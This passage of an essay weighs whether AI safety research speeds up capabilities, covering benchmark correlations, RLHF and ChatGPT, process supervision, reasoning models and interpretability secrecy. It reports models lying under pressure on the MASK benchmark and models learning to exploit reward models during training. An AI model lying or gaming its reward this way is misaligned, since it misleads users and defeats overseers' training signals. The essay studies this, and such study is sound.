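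Hendrycks and Woodside attached similar conditions to other areas. They approved of research on cooperation between AI systems if it made models disposed to help others, but not if it only made them better at playing games. They approved of automated moral philosophy if researchers used existing models, but admitted that poorly directed work could have large externalities. They included forecasting tools for political leaders only tentatively, and wanted people to discourage work in any area that started to improve general capabilities. So they mostly approved particular ways of working in an area, and a funder who goes only by the area's name will approve work they didn't.

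### Splitting truthfulness

Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to divide goals that mixed safety with capability. They split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and counted only accuracy as a capability. To describe this split, let T be the truth about some question, B what the model believes, and S what it says.

- The model is accurate if B = T.
- It is honest if S = B.
- It is truthful if S = T.

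A model that wrongly believes a bridge is safe, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it knows the bridge is unsafe and still calls it safe, it is lying despite having an accurate belief. A developer could correct the first statement by giving the model better information and the second by stopping it from lying, but only the better information would make the model more capable. Calibration concerns how confident a model is in its beliefs, and a model that knows very little can still be well calibrated.

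Christiano objected that honesty and robustness also matter commercially, which is different from claiming that they raise general capabilities. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can be accurate without being honest. It contains 1,500 cases, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each case, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about it neutrally several times to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

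Across 27 models, the rank correlation with the computing power used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Among ten leading models, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

*The MASK Benchmark* doesn't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, so a small model with little factual knowledge has fewer chances to be scored as lying. That could account for part of the negative correlation. It is much less likely to explain the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, which both had plenty of factual knowledge. At the very least, training larger models doesn't seem to make them more honest in the way it makes them more accurate.

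### The verdicts beside later measurements

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), also co-authored by Hendrycks, measured how closely many safety benchmarks track general capabilities. The table compares its figures with the 2022 verdicts. The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy.

| Area | Would general progress help with it? (2022) | Would work on it raise general capabilities? (2022) | Capabilities correlation (2024) |
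|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | Probably the reverse | No, it would lower them | MACHIAVELLI power score −46.1% |
| Machine ethics | Yes | Avoidable | ETHICS 82.2%, MACHIAVELLI −49.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Barely | Mostly no, but hand-written text examples might | Jailbreaks −28.4% to −42.8%, ANLI 81.5% |
| Calibration | Often | No | RMS calibration error 20.1%, Brier score 95.5% |
| Anomaly detection | Somewhat | Largely avoidable | Not tested |
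| Backdoor detection | No known effect | Unlikely | Not tested |
| Task preferences | Not assessed | Yes | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% |

The judgment about robustness is right for jailbreaks, since more capable chat models were no better at resisting them. For machine ethics, the result depends on the benchmark. More capable models were much better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but tended to behave slightly worse in MACHIAVELLI's adventure games, where most models had fairly similar scores.

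The older text-robustness tests track general capabilities. ANLI tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, using examples people wrote to fool the best models of the day. Hendrycks and Woodside had warned about this kind of hand-written material, so a careful reader of their survey would have been suspicious of it. Their warning applies less clearly to AdvGLUE, which adds typos, swapped words and other distortions to ordinary language questions, because people wrote only some of those distortions. AdvGLUE's capabilities correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the undistorted questions, so the distortions made little difference to what the test measured. General progress evidently helped with this sort of robustness more than "barely".

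But none of these correlations shows whether working on a safety problem makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside said in 2022 that general progress would help with moral decision-making, and on ETHICS it did. They also said that researchers could avoid externalities, and the 82.2% correlation doesn't refute that. A larger model may spot more moral considerations because it understands more of everything, but it doesn't follow that teaching a model ethics would improve its maths.

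#### A benchmark is not an area

The comparison also assumes that one or two tests can represent a whole field. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by what each benchmark's creators said it measured. The correlations between refusal tests were often close to zero or negative, which would be unlikely if the tests measured a single property. The same was true of tests for bias and for detecting unsafe content.

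A test's format often mattered more than its subject. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests in which a model writes freely and another model grades the answers. ETHICS consists of short questions and MACHIAVELLI of long games, so some of the 132-point gap between them may come from format rather than subject. Desai and colleagues found that ethics benchmarks tracked capability tests more closely than they tracked one another. This agrees with the ETHICS figure, but it also suggests that "machine ethics" is too loose a category to judge as a whole.

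Safety benchmarks can agree when they test the same narrow behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, with a separate set of jailbreak prompts. After they adjusted for how much each model knew, the two had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, although the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks were best described as measuring three different abilities, and that the one behind TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. A verdict on a whole research area is probably more reliable when the area is narrow, like "complying with harmful requests", than when it is broad, like "alignment" or "robustness".

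The 2024 study left out anomaly detection and backdoor detection because neither had suitable, well-established benchmarks. Judgments about whether work in these areas affects capabilities still rest on what researchers in them have seen so far.

### How verdicts expire

Hendrycks never meant the list to be permanent. He told Christiano in 2023 that if robustness research became the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

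Measured correlations can also change. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more of the misconceptions that people repeat. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, even larger models later reversed this trend, and by 2024 TruthfulQA's capabilities correlation was 81.2%. Anyone who had checked early on would have concluded that scaling could not improve scores. Ren and colleagues suspect something similar happened to ANLI, which may have measured a distinct weakness in the models of its day and then become just a hard reading test once models outgrew that weakness.

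Leaving an area once it becomes useful for capabilities is sensible, but it comes too late to prevent the most important externality. When a team first discovers that robustness training raises accuracy, its funder will already have approved the work, because the area had shown no effect on capabilities until then. Once many other researchers have joined the area, companies are doing the work themselves, so one safety researcher joining or leaving makes little difference.

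Suppose an area has a hundred projects that each produce one unit of safety. Ninety-nine have no externality, and one produces 50 units of capabilities. The average externality is then 0.5 units for each unit of safety, five times what Christiano assumed for safety work in general. Yet someone who inspected one project at random would have a 99% chance of finding no externality. A clean record is therefore good evidence about the typical project, but much weaker evidence that the area has no rare project with a large externality.

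### Calibration since 2025

In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside thought that calibration research left capabilities unchanged by default, because many methods adjust a finished model's confidence without changing its answers. Customers had always disliked confident errors, but AI companies have since made reducing them a prominent goal.

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that models bluff because training and testing reward guesses. The post announcing the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of asking for somebody's birthday. A model that guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, whereas a model that admits ignorance is sure to get nothing. The post also compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions:

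| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer model, but when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 99% of the time, compared with 33% for the newer model. OpenAI wanted the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors so that developers would stop training models to guess.

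Fewer errors soon became a selling point for OpenAI. Axios's *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company promoted its new default ChatGPT model as making 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in tests on high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law. That figure doesn't separate calibration from accuracy, since a model can make fewer false claims by knowing more, by hedging or by saying less.

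In practice, a model can still improve at answering questions correctly without improving at declining those it would get wrong. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions that penalises wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest and answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Decoder reported that when Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

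Artificial Analysis now counts this behaviour towards its general Intelligence Index. In version 5.0, according to a breakdown by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, a model's accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the index and its rate of avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Raising the latter rate by 20 points would add one point to the index, even if the model had learned nothing new. A safety team that used the index to measure general capabilities would therefore now record an externality whenever it taught a model to admit ignorance.

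Using confidence to improve reasoning is a more serious development. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each problem many times and threw out the attempts in which the model was least confident. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, reached 99.9%, and the method generated up to 84.7% less text than running every attempt in full. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being confident in their answers, without telling them which were right, and the models' scores on maths and science tests went up.

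Neither result is really an externality of calibration research. To throw out the worst attempts, a developer only needs to rank them by the model's confidence. A calibration method that lowered every 99% to 90% and every 80% to 70% would leave that ranking unchanged. Rewarding confidence may even damage calibration. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that confidence can become less and less tied to correctness when developers optimise for it.

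*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) is closer to what a safety team might propose. It trained models to predict, partway through their reasoning, how confident they were in their current answer. The training didn't reward shorter reasoning or cut it off, but the models still generated substantially less text. The researchers had already found that further reasoning adds little once a model is confident. Efficiency is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general capabilities, because a company that spends less on each answer can afford to generate more of them. A team that compared only accuracy before and after training could easily miss the effect.

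Not all such training makes models more useful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know". With a moderate reward, the models made significantly fewer errors without a severe loss of performance. This seems more like a small alignment tax than a capabilities externality.

By Hendrycks's rule, safety researchers should probably now leave everyday factual errors to the companies. But Hendrycks and Woodside also hoped that models' confidence would stay reliable when someone tried to manipulate them, or when a question went beyond human knowledge. Counting hallucinated claims doesn't measure either kind of reliability, so companies have less reason to fund work on them.

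## What the screens would have said about training on human feedback

RLHF is a good test of the screens because its history is long and mostly public. Safety researchers turned it into a practical method, OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and some of the people involved have since argued openly about whether the work did more harm than good.

### How RLHF works

Some tasks are easier to judge than to define. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. Researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with large neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was partly motivated by a safety concern that an AI system with a badly specified goal might achieve it in ways nobody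 wanted.

Their method repeats four steps:

1. An agent attempts a task, and the software cuts clips of one or two seconds from its attempts.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices.
4. The agent practises by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to get higher scores from the reward model.

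If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the method assumes that:

**chance that the person prefers clip 1 = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)**

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Chess ratings are used to predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Once the reward model had learned to predict people's choices, it could score everything the agent did, so people had to look at less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

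On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agent couldn't get past the first level of Qbert. But in the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the true score, because the raters gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The team also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, though no scoring formula for backflips existed.

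The experiments also showed how the method can go wrong. In some tests, a program with access to the true score, rather than a person, compared the clips. When the program made comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the true score, and an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept rallies going endlessly.

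### From robots to InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The company's alignment team set out to close the gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model practised against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation:

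**training reward = reward model's score − β × log(P(new) ÷ P(imitation))**

P(new) and P(imitation) are the probabilities that the two versions assign to an answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model is more likely to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

The raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On prompts that called for answers based only on the supplied information, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was about 25% less likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text when asked to be respectful. But when asked to be biased, it was more toxic than GPT-3, because it followed that instruction better too.

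All this was cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured an alignment tax. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
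| SQuAD 2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF alone made the model considerably worse at these tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text, and raters liked the model about as much as before. They considered the small remaining loss good news for RLHF's chances of adoption.

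### Running the screens

Few of the screens existed in 2017, but a careful funder could have asked the same questions.

| Screen | The 2017 method | InstructGPT in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Would companies want it? | Probably, in time | Yes |
| Does general performance rise? | No suitable test | Not on most standard tests, but greatly in following instructions |
| Is the area thought to be neutral? | No list to consult | No |

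In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used the method to train simulated robots and programs that played old video games. Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. But the 2017 paper gave a reason to expect that companies would later want the method. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and they called their results a step towards practical applications.

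The commercial flag was much clearer by 2020, when Critch gave preference learning one point out of ten for neglectedness. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, his team had used RLHF to train language models to summarise text, and the results seemed ready for a product. The flag was unmistakable with InstructGPT, because OpenAI's customers had supplied most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues argued that aligning existing models was a more cost-effective way to serve those customers than training larger models.

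InstructGPT could have passed or failed a before-and-after test, depending on which general metric was chosen. With ordinary text mixed into its training, its scores rose on four of the eight general language tests for which the team reported results with worked examples, and fell on the other four. Without the examples, only three scores rose. Anyone relying on these tests would have called the method roughly capabilities-neutral. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, and InstructGPT had improved greatly at both.

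These measures can differ widely, as they did for the small InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of a model over a hundred times larger, but it scored 56% on HellaSwag and the larger model scored 79%. It had less knowledge and weaker reasoning, but was much better at giving people what they had asked for. Some of the improvement came from eliciting abilities GPT-3 already had. When the team gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, raters' preference for the large InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%.

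The standard tests were also a poor match for what customers did. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. A funder would have needed a test built from real requests to detect the externality.

In their list of research areas, Hendrycks and Woodside rightly advised against training on task preferences, but too late to stop the idea from spreading. They gave this advice in 2022, about five years after the 2017 paper came out. A funder who followed it could have declined to pay for further refinements, but OpenAI didn't need that funding.

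The company-interest screen would therefore have given the earliest warning, a weak one in 2017 and a strong one by about 2020. The funder couldn't have used it to estimate how much harm to expect, and the people who know this history best still disagree about that.

### Whether RLHF brought ChatGPT forward

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January. It was Hendrycks's main example when he and Christiano argued about externalities in early 2023. He said the alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, though he didn't estimate how much earlier. ChatGPT then made Google much more competitive in AI and drew billions of dollars into the field, which in his view was "decisively hastening the onset of x-risks"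 (existential risks).

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In his view, ChatGPT made such an impression because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected people would have noticed by GPT-4's release even without ChatGPT.

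Hendrycks and Christiano had different alternatives in mind. Hendrycks compared what happened with a world in which the alignment team hadn't built InstructGPT and nobody had quickly filled the gap. Christiano mostly compared it with a world in which OpenAI trained the same model on good example conversations and released it in the same way. His point about GPT-4 relies on a third alternative, in which OpenAI had RLHF but didn't release ChatGPT. It doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4.

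#### Could imitation have replaced it?

Ouyang and colleagues tested Christiano's claim about imitation fairly directly. About 73% of the time, their raters preferred the full InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained by imitation would have failed commercially.

Other researchers were also teaching models to follow instructions by training them on large collections of existing language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. So there were other ways to build a helpful assistant in 2022, but the two they tested produced noticeably worse ones.

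Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for evidence in later products. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 by imitating highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but a commenter had found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier version. OpenAI may also have trained the two on different data, which would make the comparison less reliable. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF, behaved erratically at first. One commenter took this as a sign that imitation couldn't produce a viable product, while others thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly.

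Christiano's claim that someone else would have developed RLHF is harder to check. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed it or something equally good. The commenter who disagreed with him most replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have held back if warned. The commenter added that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. If that's right, nobody had independently reinvented the method by late 2022, although others had little reason to while OpenAI was publishing it.

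#### How large was the effect?

The same commenter guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that this was possible and thought an increase of that size, 2–5%, would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped it up by one to four weeks. The commenter expected 8–16 weeks, because more of the new money would go directly into building very powerful systems and because ChatGPT had intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

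Both figures cover more than RLHF. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, while Christiano thought its share was small. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

These guesses are close enough to be useful. Hendrycks is probably right that RLHF brought ChatGPT forward, since raters clearly preferred it to the available alternatives. It seems unlikely that ChatGPT would have taken many more years without RLHF, because the basic idea was old and companies had a strong incentive to make their models follow instructions. But even a few weeks could matter. Christiano himself assumed in 2023 that a month of faster capabilities does as much harm as ten months of faster safety research does good. On that assumption, 8–16 weeks of acceleration would cancel out about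 one and a half to three years of safety progress.

The benefit depends on timing too. One commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, which is true of the harm as well as the benefit. He had wanted RLHF early because more ambitious safety methods build on it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of that follow-up work didn't go well on GPT-3, and it turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than Christiano had expected before it became interesting. He considered this the strongest argument that his work hadn't had much impact, since safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

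### From step-by-step answers to reasoning models

Some people also trace a more recent advance, reasoning models, to safety research. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they are much better than earlier models at maths and programming. They grew out of at least three lines of research, only one of which began with a clear safety purpose.

The first strand is step-by-step prompting. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that language models did better on hard problems when they wrote out their working, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often got them to do this. The researchers were studying how well models could reason, so a screen for safety projects would not have considered their work.

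#### Process supervision

The safety strand is process supervision, giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so a model can be rewarded for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Safety researchers worried that a more capable model trained on outcomes would learn to exploit its reward. They hoped that rewarding steps people approved of would produce reasoning that people could follow and check.

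In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches. Contractors labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems, and a reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. It scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A solution with five steps, each given a 95% chance of being correct, would score 0.77. If one of those steps were given only a 30% chance, the score would fall to 0.24.

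To test the reward model, the team generated many solutions to each problem with a version of GPT-4 and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems from a well-known maths benchmark. On recent science and maths exams that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data, the chosen solution was correct for 72.9% of problems with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision.

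Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI announced the paper in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), where it added the qualifier "at least in the math domain" and said that nobody knew how widely the result would hold. A commenter on a forum post of the announcement objected that the experiments were about capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

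The objection is fair. The paper gives good reasons to expect safer reasoning but measures only how many problems the system solved, so readers can't tell from it whether safety improved more than capability. A screen would have flagged the project straight away, because reasoning is a general capability and a higher maths score was the main result. In the project's favour, the team deliberately didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, although they called this a natural next step.

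They also released their labels, hoping to encourage alignment research. Other researchers took up the method, but much of their work was aimed at better maths. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that generated step labels automatically to avoid paying people to write them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives process supervision as one example of how to make a finished model more capable, and puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%.

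#### Did process supervision lead to o1?

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but it published little about how the training worked. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought o1 had learned from human examples of step-by-step reasoning, but this was an inference by people outside OpenAI.

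There is firmer evidence that some of the same people worked on both process supervision and o1. Hunter Lightman, the first author of the process supervision paper, appears in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview about how o1 was developed. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a talk from October 2024, introduces Giambattista Parascandolo as a key contributor to o1. Lightman and colleagues had earlier thanked him for helping with their maths training data. These researchers presumably brought what they had learned to o1. But the overlap doesn't show that o1's training rewarded individual steps, which AE Studio assumed when it used o1 as an example of a negative alignment tax.

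#### Training on checkable answers

The third strand needs neither human preferences nor step labels. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a computer could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward if it was correct and another if it followed the required format. The training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

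**advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

If all 16 answers follow the format but only four are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model's score on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer, although no one had shown it how to reason.

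DeepSeek's researchers decided against using a neural reward model to score the reasoning, either step by step or by its outcome, because they had found that a model learns to exploit such reward models during large-scale training. So the best-documented procedure for training a reasoning model leaves out the method that Lightman and colleagues had recommended.

RLHF has a better-documented connection to R1-Zero. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, is a simpler version of PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. The link is still fairly weak, because PPO works with any kind of reward. Preferences had a more direct role in the finished model, R1. To make it helpful as well as good at maths, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, in which another language model, rather than a person, had chosen the better answer. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the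 last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit them.

R1 also had a small alignment tax. R1-Zero had often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

If a funder had stopped *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023, reasoning models would probably still have arrived, since DeepSeek built one without process supervision and step-by-step prompting came from other research. They might have arrived later, because DeepSeek published its results four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much *Let's Verify Step by Step* helped with o1.

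In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewarded only the outcome, and that scores from reward models that grade each step were often noisy. They worked at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and were trying to make better use of those scores. The goal in their title is to "enhance LLM reasoning".

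## Tracing what an idea makes possible, with interpretability as the test

Most of RLHF's influence came years after the 2017 paper, through products and methods that other people built on it. A funder could have tried to foresee this by asking what the research would let others do next.

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), alignment researcher Charlie Steiner compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where players have to unlock some technologies before others. At the far end of the tree are several kinds of superintelligent AI, some safe and some dangerous. As soon as anyone unlocks one, the hastiest researchers start building it, so safety researchers want to reach a safe kind first. They have little control over the other players. Some of these players want to unlock as much as possible for its own sake, some want profit, and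 some are rushing towards the nearest superintelligence, whichever kind it is.

In this model, nobody can tell from a result alone whether it is good or bad. A method that keeps AI systems reliable in unfamiliar situations could bring either safe or dangerous superintelligence closer, depending on which one still requires the method and who adopts it. Steiner worries less about safety research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that helps make a completely new ability possible.

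### From the model to a screen

Steiner suggests asking whether other people would like to use the research too, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He also recommends listing the part of the tree that the project affects and writing short stories about its intended and unintended uses. As a screen, this comes to three steps:

1. List what other people could do next with the result.
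2. For each use, work out who would want to pursue it.
3. Estimate how easily they could do so, and how long they would have taken without the result.

Critch has argued for taking the second step especially seriously. In his view, no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it. A tool for understanding a model's internals can help a careful developer find a flaw, but it can also help a developer who is racing competitors work faster. Critch offers no shortcut for telling which will happen, so researchers have to think about the actual companies and governments that will use their ideas. The same result could pass the screen if a team shows it to five colleagues and fail if the team presents it at a conference.

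At the third step, one might object that a safety team's paper would be negligible, since Steiner guessed that there were about 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. But he counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at one leading machine-learning conference in 2022, so a good new paper would add a fiftieth to that. Few of the 50 had much to do with superintelligent AI, which a safety team would have in mind, so he guessed that the effective number of competitors was about ten. That number has probably risen since 2023, because many more people now work on very powerful AI, but a funder should still compare a project with other work on the same narrow problem, not with the whole field.

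### Whether to publish interpretability research

Earlier in 2023, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had asked similar questions about interpretability. They thought it could advance capabilities by producing a useful insight directly, by giving someone else an idea, or by speeding up trial and error, since developers could check whether a model had learned what they wanted. They thought the decision to publish a result depended on how much it would help alignment compared with capabilities.

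They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can change how people design and train models. Methods for detecting what a model represents seemed less risky. Finding another example of a familiar kind of circuit, a group of network components that together carry out a recognisable function, seemed hardly risky at all. They would share work widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and show the rest to a few trusted people first. They also warned that a few publications probably account for most of the effect on capabilities, so a run of harmless minor results is weak evidence that a major one will be harmless.

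Nate Soares argued for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He considered interpretability some of the best safety research that many people could work on, and he didn't think the field was close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to matter for safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first. He thought they should then share their results only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that this would slow the research, and he thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

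A forum user called 1a3orn replied that Soares was underestimating the downside of secrecy. Secrecy might be tolerable if one big insight could solve interpretability. But much of the field's output is software tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults, as happened with cars and guns. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where every developer could easily look inside a model.

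Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also opposed secrecy. He wanted a large academic field and thought barriers to sharing work would seriously damage it. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models, but he considered more distant effects too hard to predict and thought worrying about them would paralyse people. Nanda and Steiner both think that if publishing a result would do harm, the team should usually have worked on something else. This implies screening projects at the start, when the team knows least about what it will find.

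One of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought interpretability had hardly improved capabilities because it was still very bad at explaining models. In this researcher's view, detecting deception would require a far deeper understanding, which would probably also allow large capability improvements. If this is right, the record up to 2023 is weak evidence about how the most important results would affect capabilities.

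### Induction heads

The best-documented case of interpretability helping capabilities began with a safety project at Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) in the hope that working out the computations inside language models would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones.

They were studying transformers, which read text as tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token, an attention head compares it with the earlier ones and takes information from those that match what it is looking for. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern the model has already seen in the text. Suppose a story mentions Harry Potter and later uses the word "Harry" again. The model completes the name in two steps:

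1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Potter" now carries the information that it followed "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head looks for a token with that record, finds "Potter", and makes "Potter" more likely to come next.

This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model never saw together in training. Olsson and colleagues suspected that more flexible versions of the same process account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They analysed 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improves. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off made in-context learning much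 worse in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Later work supports them, at least for fairly small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off all the induction heads in three models while they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

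If a reviewer had applied the screen to the Anthropic paper in March 2022, the notes might have looked like this:

| Possible next use | Who would want it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Find more circuits in larger models | Interpretability researchers | Slowly, because larger models are harder to analyse |
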